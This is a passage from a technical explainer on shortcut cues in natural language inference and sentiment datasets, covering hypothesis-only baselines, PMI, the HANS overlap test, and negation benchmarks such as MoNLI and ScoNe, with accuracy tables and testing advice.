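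### A classifier that never sees the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier measures how much these clues give away. The tester deletes the premise from every training and test pair, keeps the labels, and otherwise trains as usual. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which uses the result to discount shortcuts in later training, does this with a pretrained encoder called ELECTRA. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

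loss = −log(probability of the correct label)

If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, the trained classifier could do no better than always predicting the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that adds up evidence from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a BiLSTM. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

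| Dataset | fastText | BiLSTM | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0 | 69.0 | 34 |
| MNLI, genres in the training data | 53.9 | 55.5 | 35 |
| MNLI, other genres | 52.3 | 55.2 | 35 |

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* repeated the check with logistic regression, another method that adds up evidence from words, and got 54.3 per cent on MNLI. The method scored only 42 to 43 per cent on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a strong model. On RTE, which has two labels, it scored 47.7 per cent, no better than chance.

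Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artefacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MNLI. These shares are too high because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a share r of the hypotheses reveal their label and the rest contain no clue, so the classifier guesses them correctly one time in three. Its accuracy is then r + (1 − r)/3, which makes r about 50 per cent for SNLI and 31 per cent for MNLI. These estimates are rough because most real clues are partial, but they reflect the size of the problem better than the raw accuracies do.

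A high hypothesis-only score also doesn't always mean that the hypotheses were written carelessly. Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets, and on six the classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label. In one dataset, the hypotheses describe a participant in an event, for example whether it was conscious, moved or changed. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6 per cent there, while the best published result for models that saw both sentences was 80.6. Anyone who knows the words can tell from the hypotheses alone that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" false, and a classifier that has learned to separate the two has learned something about the world.

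In another dataset, a program made hypotheses by swapping in supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the classifier's answers and concluded that it had probably learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of "not entailed". A list of suspicious words would not have revealed this, so testers should also read some of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right.

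### Measuring the link between a word and a label

The simplest measure of a shortcut is the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88 per cent of them in contradictions. "Tall" appeared in neutral examples 93 per cent of the time, and "instrument" in entailment examples 90 per cent.

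Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

A PMI of zero means no link, and a positive value means that the pair occurs more often than chance predicts. In an invented example, a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and 1,000 of the 30,000 contain "not": 600 contradictions, 200 neutral hypotheses and 200 entailments.

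PMI("not", contradiction) = log [ (600/30,000) / (1,000/30,000 × 1/3) ] = log 1.8 ≈ 0.59

PMI("not", entailment) = log [ (200/30,000) / (1,000/30,000 × 1/3) ] = log 0.6 ≈ −0.51

PMI can overrate rare words. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of log 3, or 1.10, and would rank above "not" although it affects almost no items. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI. In the invented dataset, this lowers the rare word's PMI to 0.06 but that of "not" only to 0.48. Even after this adjustment, the top words in the real datasets are not very frequent. Workers used many different tricks, so deleting a short list of words would leave most of the clues in place.

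### What one added "not" can do

The two PMI values for "not" in the invented dataset differ by 1.10, or log 3, because contradictions outnumber entailments three to one among hypotheses with "not", while the labels are equally common overall. A classifier that only adds up cues will therefore raise the contradiction score by 1.10 relative to the entailment score whenever a hypothesis contains "not". Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by three.

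For example, such a classifier might favour entailment over contradiction by 70 to 30 for a sentence pair, ignoring the neutral label. Adding "and false is not true" to the hypothesis would change the ratio to 70 to 90, so the classifier would predict contradiction even though the meaning is the same.

The invented "not" multiplies the odds of contradiction, against the other two labels together, by 3.1. This is realistic, since *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that "never" multiplies the same odds in MNLI by 2.86. But a factor of three flips a pair from entailment to contradiction only if entailment had less than three quarters of the probability. Fine-tuned encoders are usually far more confident than that, and a pair judged 98 to 2 would need a factor of 49. This mechanism can therefore cause large losses only if the encoder gives the cue much more weight than the counts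 justify. *Competency Problems* (2021), a theoretical study of such correlations, reports that models give simple features too much weight.

A bigger problem for the explanation is that, in tests by Naik and colleagues, the clause increased false "neutral" answers rather than false "contradiction" ones. They suspect this happened because the clause made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. The added length may also have outweighed the "not". Its five words lengthen a seven-word hypothesis to twelve, and half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral. Length is a weaker clue in MNLI, however.

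### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split each test set into "easy" items, which it labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it did not. They then trained three strong networks of the time on complete pairs and tested them on both parts. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4 per cent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 on the hard part. On MNLI test items from the same genres as the training data, it scored 87.6 and 64.1. The gaps for the other two networks were similar or larger.

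Gururangan and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely heavily on artefacts. But hard items may be difficult for other reasons, such as a wrong label or an unusual hypothesis. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* split MNLI in a similar way and tested OLMo 3 32B, a general language model, by zero-shot prompting, which means asking for the label without training the model on the task. OLMo scored 93.6 per cent on easy items and 87.4 per cent on hard ones. So a gap of about six points appears even without fine-tuning on MNLI's clues, although the model's pretraining text may have contained similar material. OLMo's error rate was about twice as high on hard items as on easy ones, while DIIN's was nearly three times as high. Some of DIIN's gap therefore probably reflects difficulty rather than shortcuts.

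Training only on hard items doesn't remove the clues. If a developer drops every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue for those labels.

### Word overlap

Another cue is whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect. An easy way to write an entailment is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. When the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, a classifier that predicts "entailment" will therefore nearly always be right.

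McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether classifiers do this. It targets three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before. The last column shows how accurate BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, is on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

| Rule | Premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Pair where the rule fails | BERT |
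|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 4% |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 16% |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", so guessing between the two answers would score 50 per cent. BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI. On HANS it answered "entailment" for nearly every pair, so it scored 95 to 99 per cent on the pairs where that was the right answer. Three older networks scored between 1 and 11 per cent on the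 pairs that are not entailed.

BERT got few examples right, and its accuracy varied with sentence structure. It scored 39 per cent when the premise joined two nouns with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor"), but zero when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75 per cent) and non-entailed pairs (77 per cent), so their errors, unlike BERT's, don't follow the overlap rule.

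The same rule would explain why most of the older systems scored far below chance on Naik and colleagues' antonym test. "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" differ in one word, so a classifier that relies on overlap would call the pair an entailment.

### Single words in film reviews

Single words predict SST-2's labels well, even though the reviewers who wrote its sentences were not writing to fit a label. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took the SST-2 sentences that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in five random word orders. They found the most influential word in each sentence with LIME, a method that hides words at random and records how the classifier's confidence changes. The sentence's label was positive every time that word was positive, and negative in 94.4 per cent of the cases where it was negative. Pham and colleagues estimate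 that one word can predict at least 60 per cent of the labels in the validation set.

These figures overstate how well a single word predicts the label, because LIME picked the word after the classifier had processed the whole sentence, and the selection left out the sentences whose classification depends most on word order. Still, if one word determines 60 per cent of the labels and guessing gets half of the rest right, accuracy is 80 per cent. In practice, a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from separate words and ignores their order, scored a similar 81.8 per cent on whole sentences when Socher and colleagues introduced the treebank. Their network, designed to combine phrases, scored 85.4 per cent.

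It is debatable whether a word like "thrilling" should count as a shortcut. *Competency Problems* assumes that no single feature should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task. That is reasonable for NLI, where the label describes a relation between two sentences. In a review, however, "thrilling" is legitimate evidence of the writer's opinion, and the classifier's mistake is to ignore the words that modify it. Developers therefore have no reason to remove such words from the training data, but testers do need sentences in which the strongest word suggests the wrong label, like the one about a film that "won't do much to enhance the franchise".

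### Why training favours these cues

Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, and learning a frequent cue lowers it quickly. At the start, an NLI classifier gives each label a probability of about one third, so the loss on each pair is about log 3, or 1.10. Suppose a cue soon raises the correct label's probability to 0.9 on the pairs that contain it. The loss on those pairs falls to 0.11, and the correction that training applies to the correct label's score, which equals one minus its probability, falls from 0.67 to 0.10. Further training on these pairs then does little to make the network learn how the two sentences are related. The cue is also simpler to represent, because linking "nobody" to contradiction requires only one word, while working out who paid whom requires combining several words from both sentences.

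Counterexamples could correct the habit, but MNLI has very few:

| Rule | Training pairs that fit it | Training pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The training set has 392,702 pairs, so a classifier that got all 261 counterexamples wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. About half of the counterexamples (133) have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". The classifier can get those right with another shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation.

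BERT probably failed on HANS because MNLI had too few examples that would teach it to use its knowledge of grammar. McCoy and colleagues infer this from the fact that the same pretrained model did well on tests of whether a verb agrees with its subject, which require telling subjects from objects. When they added examples like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's HANS scores rose to about 100 per cent.

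Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. *Competency Problems* proves that if writers have any bias at all, statistically significant correlations become more likely as the dataset grows. Suppose 40 per cent of hypotheses containing a certain word are contradictions, when a third would be expected. In 100 such hypotheses, the excess is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. In 10,000, it is about 14 standard errors, so the same preference is now a dependable pattern that training can pick up.

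### Whether a given classifier uses the cue

The training data alone do not determine how much a classifier relies on a shortcut such as word overlap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same MNLI training data. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary MNLI items, but their scores on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. A team should therefore test the copy it intends to deploy, and test again after retraining.

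A quick check for shortcuts needs only labelled data and a list of words. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes a common way to divide MNLI into six groups, by label and by whether the pair contains a negation word such as "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Among pairs that contain these words, a classifier that relies on them will do well on contradictions and badly on entailments and neutral pairs. Its accuracy on the worst group is more informative than its average accuracy, because entailments and neutral pairs with negation words are too rare to affect the average much.

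Groups can still differ in other ways, and pairs with negation may be harder. Ravuru and Srivastava address this by editing the pairs. They first check whether a classifier gives the suspected label too often on pairs that contain the cue but have another label. Then they have GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove the cue without changing the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checks the result. They count the cue as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the suspected label.

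By this test, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI cues examined and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa did not use contradiction cues that BERT relied on, although both had the same training data. The method found no such cues in use on sentiment data. But it searches for patterns that are not needed for the task, so it may well miss words like "thrilling". A cue can also count as used if it shifts the model's probabilities but changes few of its answers.

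Classifiers that have learned a cue can sometimes still use the rest of the input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a classifier had labelled correctly without the premise and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. Models trained on both sentences could still use the edited premise, despite a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

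Current general models can do well without the best-known cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested eight of them on 148 new pairs written by two other language models, which were told to avoid such cues, and the eight scored 93 to 98 per cent. However, the pairs are easier than MNLI's, and usually only one volunteer had checked each label. The eight models still seem to use cues when they are available. When all nouns were deleted, they kept more of their accuracy on new pairs written in MNLI's style than on the pairs written to avoid cues.

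Shortcuts explain a large part of the failures, but not all. Word overlap and negation words accounted for 42 of the 100 errors that Naik and colleagues read. Shortcuts are even less likely to explain the failures on misspellings. A misspelling adds no word that is typical of a label. It can hide one, as when "nobody" becomes "nobdoy", but the words most strongly tied to a label are too rare for a typo in one random word to hit them often. Yet one misspelled word per pair lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores by several points. The more likely cause is that the model receives a misspelled word as unfamiliar pieces, and removing every artefact from MNLI would not change that.

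## Testing negation

A classifier can fail on negation in two opposite ways. It may treat "not" as a sign of contradiction or of a bad review wherever it appears, or it may ignore "not" where the word changes the meaning. A single accuracy score on negated text doesn't distinguish between these failures, and a classifier with one of them often scores well on a test for the other.

### A test for each failure

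For NLI, a tester can take a premise and hypothesis that state the same fact and then negate either or both. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, did this with an MNLI pair about a vacant lot. The last two columns show what each kind of faulty classifier would answer.

| Premise: the lot it is built on... | Hypothesis: the lot... | Right label | If "not" is ignored | If "not" in the hypothesis means contradiction |
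|---|---|---|---|---|
| had been vacant | had been vacant | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| had been vacant | had not been vacant | contradiction | entailment (wrong) | contradiction |
| had not been vacant | had been vacant | contradiction | entailment (wrong) | entailment (wrong) |
| had not been vacant | had not been vacant | entailment | entailment | contradiction (wrong) |

Both faulty classifiers score 50 per cent, but they fail on different rows. The classifier that ignores "not" fails when exactly one sentence is negated. The classifier that relies on the cue responds only to the hypothesis, so it fails whenever the premise is negated.

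A sentiment test needs a negation that applies to the opinion and another that doesn't:

| Sentence | Right answer | If "not" is ignored | If "not" always counts as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting is good. | positive | positive | positive |
| The acting is not good. | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |
| The acting is not bad. | less negative than "bad" | as negative as "bad" (wrong) | more negative than "bad" (wrong) |
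| Even if you have not read the book, the acting is good. | positive | positive | negative (wrong) |

Testers tend to write negated praise first, as in the second row, but a classifier that treats every "not" as a sign of a negative review passes that test. CheckList's negation tests mostly detect classifiers that ignore "not", a fault that adding the clause "and false is not true" cannot reveal.

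Real classifiers show both failures, sometimes after training on the same data. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Wallace and others added negation words to SNLI hypotheses. Accuracy fell to almost zero on pairs whose correct label was entailment or neutral, as would happen if the classifier treated those words as signs of contradiction. Yet BERT fine-tuned on SNLI ignored "not" almost completely in the MoNLI test described below, where both sentences contained the word.

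### How often negation matters in the benchmarks

Hossain and colleagues used a program to detect negation in several large collections of English. It found negation in 23 to 30 per cent of sentences in reviews, conversations and books, but only 9 per cent in Wikipedia. The figure for SNLI was 1.2 per cent, because captions describe what a picture shows rather than what is missing from it. RTE, the small two-label dataset, had 7.2 per cent. MNLI had 22.6 per cent, about as much as ordinary English, so a shortage of negation can't explain why classifiers trained on it fail.

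MNLI has too little negation that affects the answer in varied ways. Hossain and colleagues read 100 negated pairs from each dataset and asked whether deleting the negation would change the label. For example, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" entails that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. The table gives the percentage of negations that a classifier could ignore.

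| Dataset | All pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 48 | 38 | 24 | 93 |
| MNLI | 52 | 78 | 24 | 83 |
| RTE | 76 | 77 | 75 (no entailment) | |

The figures for single labels are rough because each comes from only part of a sample of 100, but the MNLI row suggests how training on one dataset could produce both faults. When a negation matters in MNLI, the label is usually contradiction. In the other two classes, a classifier can ignore about four in five negations. Training therefore rewards a classifier for linking "not" to contradiction in some contexts and ignoring it in others, and seldom requires it to work out what "not" applies to.

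Ordinary test items hide the problem because they have the same composition as the training data. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI scored 87.9 per cent on the validation set and 88.0 per cent on the pairs in it that contain negation. A developer who checked only those pairs would conclude that the model had no difficulty with negation.

### Newly written negated pairs

Hossain and colleagues then wrote pairs in which negation matters more often. They drew 500 pairs at random from each of the three datasets and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, making three new pairs from each original, 4,500 in all. Two people labelled each new pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. Before that step, the two labellers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85 for the RTE pairs, 0.81 for SNLI and 0.72 for MNLI (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect).

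People had to label the negated pairs because no rule gives the new label. The pattern in the vacant lot example holds only when the premise and hypothesis state the same fact. "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers", but if they are not working on computers, they may or may not be near them, so negating the premise makes the pair neutral. Negating both sentences also makes it neutral. A script that assumed the pattern in the first table would mislabel both pairs.

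The next table gives accuracy in per cent. "Most common label" is the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label among the new pairs.

| Training data | Classifier | Original validation pairs | New negated pairs | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 87.9 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| MNLI | XLNet | 86.7 | 66.3 | 39.3 |
| MNLI | BERT | 83.2 | 63.9 | 39.3 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 91.6 | 51.9 | 56.5 |
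| SNLI | XLNet | 90.6 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.9 | 44.4 | 56.5 |
| RTE | RoBERTa | 75.8 | 62.5 | 78.9 |
| RTE | XLNet | 69.9 | 60.9 | 78.9 |
| RTE | BERT | 66.1 | 57.6 | 78.9 |

On the MNLI pairs, all three encoders have a retained performance (R) of about 61 per cent if chance is one third. The SNLI and RTE scores make the encoders look worse at negation than they are. A negated caption gives little information about a scene, so 62 per cent of the SNLI pairs with a negated premise and a plain hypothesis are neutral. Training on equal numbers of each label does not teach a classifier to predict "neutral" that often, so it would lose points on this set even if it handled "not" fairly well. The MNLI labels are more evenly distributed, so those pairs give the fairest measure of the three.

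The same imbalance makes it harder to judge whether further training helps. Hossain and colleagues added 70 per cent of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the remaining 30 per cent. Accuracy on the RTE pairs rose from 59–64 per cent to 84–88 per cent, but always answering "no entailment" scores about 79 per cent, so much of the gain may come from learning which label is common. On the MNLI pairs, where always choosing the most common label helps little, the three encoders rose only from about 64 per cent to 66–70 per cent. The roughly 1,000 added pairs were a tiny fraction of MNLI's training set, so this result doesn't prove that encoders can't learn negation, and the next two datasets suggest that they can.

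### Entailments that "not" turns round

Flowers are plants, so "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but not the reverse. Negating both sentences reverses the entailment. If the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but children who are not holding flowers may still be holding another plant. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built the MoNLI dataset on this reversal.

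Geiger and colleagues took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific one from WordNet. They paired each original with its edited copy in both directions, so exactly half of the pairs are entailments and half are neutral. Of the 2,678 pairs, 1,202 have the changed noun in the scope of "not" and 1,476 do not. Every replacement noun occurs in SNLI's training data, and the researchers removed unnatural sentences by hand, so unfamiliar words and strange grammar can't explain a failure.

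BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 94.4 per cent without negation and 2.2 per cent with it, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A classifier that handles the nouns correctly but ignores "not" would give the opposite of the right answer on nearly every negated pair and score about 6 per cent, close to BERT's score. The older network ESIM scored 86.6 per cent without negation and 39.4 per cent with it. BERT's better word knowledge lowered its score on the negated pairs because BERT consistently applied it as if "not" were absent.

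Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. About 18,000 MNLI examples do, but when Geiger and colleagues added MNLI to the training data, the results hardly changed. Models can evidently classify those examples without this kind of reasoning. Training directly on some of the negated MoNLI pairs worked. BERT then scored 90.0 per cent on negated pairs whose nouns it had not seen in negated sentences, and it kept 90.5 per cent on SNLI. ESIM reached 96.2 per cent on the negated pairs, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9 to 56.9, which shows why the ordinary test is worth rerunning after any repair. BERT without pretraining reached only 62.3 per cent, so BERT learned which nouns include which others in pretraining and learned the rule for "not" in fine-tuning.

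### Scope and double negation

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that it negates. MoNLI can't test whether a classifier recognizes scope, because every "not" in it covers the changed noun, so a classifier could pass by reversing its answer whenever "not" appears. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) expands each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated pairs into a set of six pairs. In each pair, the hypothesis repeats the premise with a change such as "racehorse" in place of "horse".

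The table shows percentage scores for DeBERTa, a later encoder in the same family as BERT, after three kinds of training. "Standard" training uses MNLI, ANLI and a third NLI dataset based on fact-checking.

| Premise (shortened) | Effect on the label | Standard | Standard + MoNLI | Standard + Hossain's negated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | none | 82.0 | 96.2 | 91.3 |
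| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | none | 86.0 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | none | 81.5 | 99.5 | 83.0 |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | none (they cancel) | 91.0 | 8.9 | 70.4 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | reversed | 5.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important | reversed | 5.0 | 100.0 | 29.0 |

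After standard training, DeBERTa ignored negation and scored 5 per cent on both rows where the label reverses. After training on MoNLI, it scored 100 per cent on those rows, and its scores on the second and third rows stayed high, so it had learned more than to reverse its answer whenever "not" appears. But its score where two negations cancel fell from 91.0 to 8.9 per cent. It seems to have learned to reverse its answer whenever one or more negations cover the noun. MoNLI contains no pair that contradicts this rule, so testing on MoNLI alone would not have revealed the problem.

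When She et al. also trained DeBERTa on ScoNe's own training pairs, it scored 100 per cent on all six rows with new nouns. Encoders can therefore learn both scope and cancellation from suitable examples, at least for the constructions those examples contain.

Overall accuracy was equally misleading for a prompted model. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a general model from 2022, scored 82 per cent on ScoNe with its best prompt, which included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. But a program that ignored every negation would score about 67 per cent, since four of the six conditions need no reversal. The model scored between 89 and 99 per cent on those four, 69 per cent with a single negation over the noun, and 43 per cent when a second, irrelevant negation was present. It did far better at completing short stories that required the same kind of reasoning. Without examples, 92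 per cent of its continuations were coherent, so some of its errors on ScoNe came from the form of the NLI question.

Negation can also cover less than a clause. "Not the first time that they pulled that off" denies only that it was the first time, so it entails that they pulled it off. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tests such cases in its NaN-NLI suite. The best model was a RoBERTa trained on MNLI and the negated pairs of Hossain and colleagues. The hardest items combined negation with a quantifier, a word such as "all" or "many". *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that language models of the time had low zero-shot scores on most such NLI tests, and that larger models did little better. Test suites and training data that add "not" only to main verbs will miss these cases.

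### Why "not" does not simply reverse a sentiment

In sentiment classification, the right label for a negated sentence is less certain. Socher and colleagues noted that a film that is "not terrible" need not be good. On an invented scale from −1 to +1, with "terrible" at −0.9 and "great" at +0.9, treating "not" as a change of sign would wrongly make "not terrible" mean the same as "great".

Another simple rule is that "not" moves a word's score a fixed distance towards the opposite end of the scale. With a distance of 0.8, "not terrible" lands at −0.1, "not bad" at +0.2, "not good" at −0.2 and "not great" at +0.1. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it still fails for "not great", which literally denies only high praise but is often a polite way of calling something poor. It also fails for "not only good", where "not" applies to "only", so the praise remains and the reader expects more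 to follow.

These differences limit which labels a tester can assign. "Negative" is safe for "The acting is not good". For "not great", "not bad" and "not terrible", a directional test is safer, such as checking that "not terrible" gets a higher positive probability than "terrible". "Not only good" should be classified as positive, with a positive probability at least as high as that of "good". If the tester needs exact labels for the uncertain phrases, several people should label each complete sentence, and the tester should keep only the sentences they agree on. Many mild phrases have no correct label when there are only two choices, as in SST-2.

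Most negations in real reviews don't affect the sentiment label. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found negation in 16 per cent of SST-2's sentences and phrases, against 23 to 30 per cent of sentences in general English. They read the 263 negated items in the validation set and judged that 63 per cent would keep their label if the negation were removed. For example, one review calls a film "an eye-opener" for anyone "unfamiliar" with Pentecostal practices, and it would still be positive without the "un-". Prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less" made up 28 per cent of the negations. These affected the label in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for separate words such as "not" and "never".

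RoBERTa scored 0.94 on SST-2 items without negation and 0.93 on items with it (macro F1, an average over the two labels that counts both false alarms and misses). Among the negated items, it scored 0.95 where the negation was unimportant and 0.86 where it mattered. The second group has only about 97 items, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain, but its direction fits the inference of Barnes and colleagues that sentiment classifiers learn to ignore most negations.

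One important negation is in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which SST-2 labels negative. Deleting "not" turns the sentence into high praise. A film that isn't the ultimate gangster movie could still be very good, so the negative label depends on the convention that reviewers mention a missed superlative only when they are disappointed. A classifier that gives this sentence a 55 per cent probability of being positive makes a smaller mistake than one that gives it 99 per cent, though both errors lower accuracy equally. For important negations, testers should therefore compare both labels and probabilities before and after deleting the negation.

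The split by importance is also the easiest useful test for a team with its own data. Someone reads a few hundred negated texts from real traffic, marks whether deleting the negation would change the label, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the two groups. This takes about a day and requires no synthetic sentences.

### Matching events and multiplying polarities

A classifier that handles negation in NLI has to do two things: decide whether the sentences are about the same event, and compare whether each affirms or denies it. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose that language models keep these steps separate. Each sentence has an event, meaning who did what to what, and a polarity, which is +1 if the sentence affirms the event and −1 if it denies it. The match value is 1 if the events are the same and 0 otherwise. The answer then depends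 on a product:

result = match × premise polarity × hypothesis polarity

A result of +1 means entailment, −1 means contradiction and 0 means neutral. With several premises, the model would add up their results, and only the matching premise would contribute.

In a singly negated pair, the premise is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the hypothesis is "John visited PlaceA". The events match, so the result is 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, a contradiction. If the hypothesis is also negated, the result is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +1, an entailment. If the singly negated pair has PlaceB in the hypothesis instead, the match value is 0 and so is the result. A classifier that treats "not" as a cue gets this last case wrong, because the word is still in the premise but no longer affects the result.

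Doan and colleagues first used zero-shot prompting to test seven open models, of about 4 to 12 billion parameters, on simple sentences of this kind. The models chose between "must be true", "must be false" and "cannot be determined". The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Matching events | Mismatched events | One relevant premise among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
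| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Four of the seven models stayed below 60 per cent on mismatched events. Two of them, OLMo and Granite, compared polarities well when the events matched, so their difficulty was recognising that a premise was irrelevant. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "true" to nearly everything, which is a bias towards one label and shows little about how they process negation.

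Doan and colleagues ran the causal tests on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. As a model processes a prompt, it holds a long list of numbers for each token. They searched these numbers for a small part that carries one quantity, such as whether the two polarities agree. They then copied that part from one prompt's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. Replacing the part for polarity agreement produced the predicted answer in over 99 per cent of cases in both models, even in the worst control condition. Replacing the part for event matching produced it in 88 and 91 per cent of cases at the end of the hypothesis, and in 63 to 69 per cent just before the answer.

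Doan and colleagues also tried to turn "cannot be determined" into a definite answer. Replacing either part alone gave the target answer in at most 12.5 per cent of cases. Replacing both gave it in 92 to 99 per cent for Qwen3-8B and in 63 to 92 per cent for Phi-4 Mini, so the two parts work together. It is less clear whether the models multiply anything. When the researchers copied the agreement part from a prompt with mismatched events, the answer usually flipped even where it should have stayed the same. The models may not compute agreement unless the events match. For matching events, agreement and the final choice between "true" and "false" always coincide, so the experiment can't separate them.

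The part for polarity agreement, which was found using "did not", worked almost as well for "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". This suggests that the models represent negation in general rather than one particular wording. The whole process was less reliable on 155 sets of four MNLI pairs built like the vacant-lot table. Qwen3-8B got 80.2 per cent of the pairs right, but it got all four right in only 54.8 per cent of the sets. The corresponding figures for Phi-4 Mini were 54.8 and 18.1 per cent. Real sentences seldom describe an event in identical words, and Doan and colleagues suspect that matching these descriptions is the bottleneck.

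The hypothesis can give the wrong answer when the subjects differ. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the formula gives "cannot be determined". The experiments also don't show how classifiers fail, since Doan and colleagues chose two general models that had passed the behavioural tests. The nearest evidence for a fine-tuned encoder comes from Geiger and colleagues, who made similar swaps inside BERT after training it on MoNLI. For large parts of the dataset, BERT behaved as if it first found the relation between the two nouns and then reversed it under "not".

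Separating matching from the handling of negation still helps a tester locate a fault. If a classifier fails a negated pair, the tester can delete every negation and run the pair again. If the classifier still fails, this suggests a problem with matching, which more negated training examples probably won't fix. If it passes, the problem is more likely in how it handles "not".

### When the question contains the negation

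A team that prompts a general model instead of fine-tuning an encoder can accidentally introduce negation in the wording of its question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one example, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is probable that he will be there. They also asked negated versions, such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", which they scored as equivalent.

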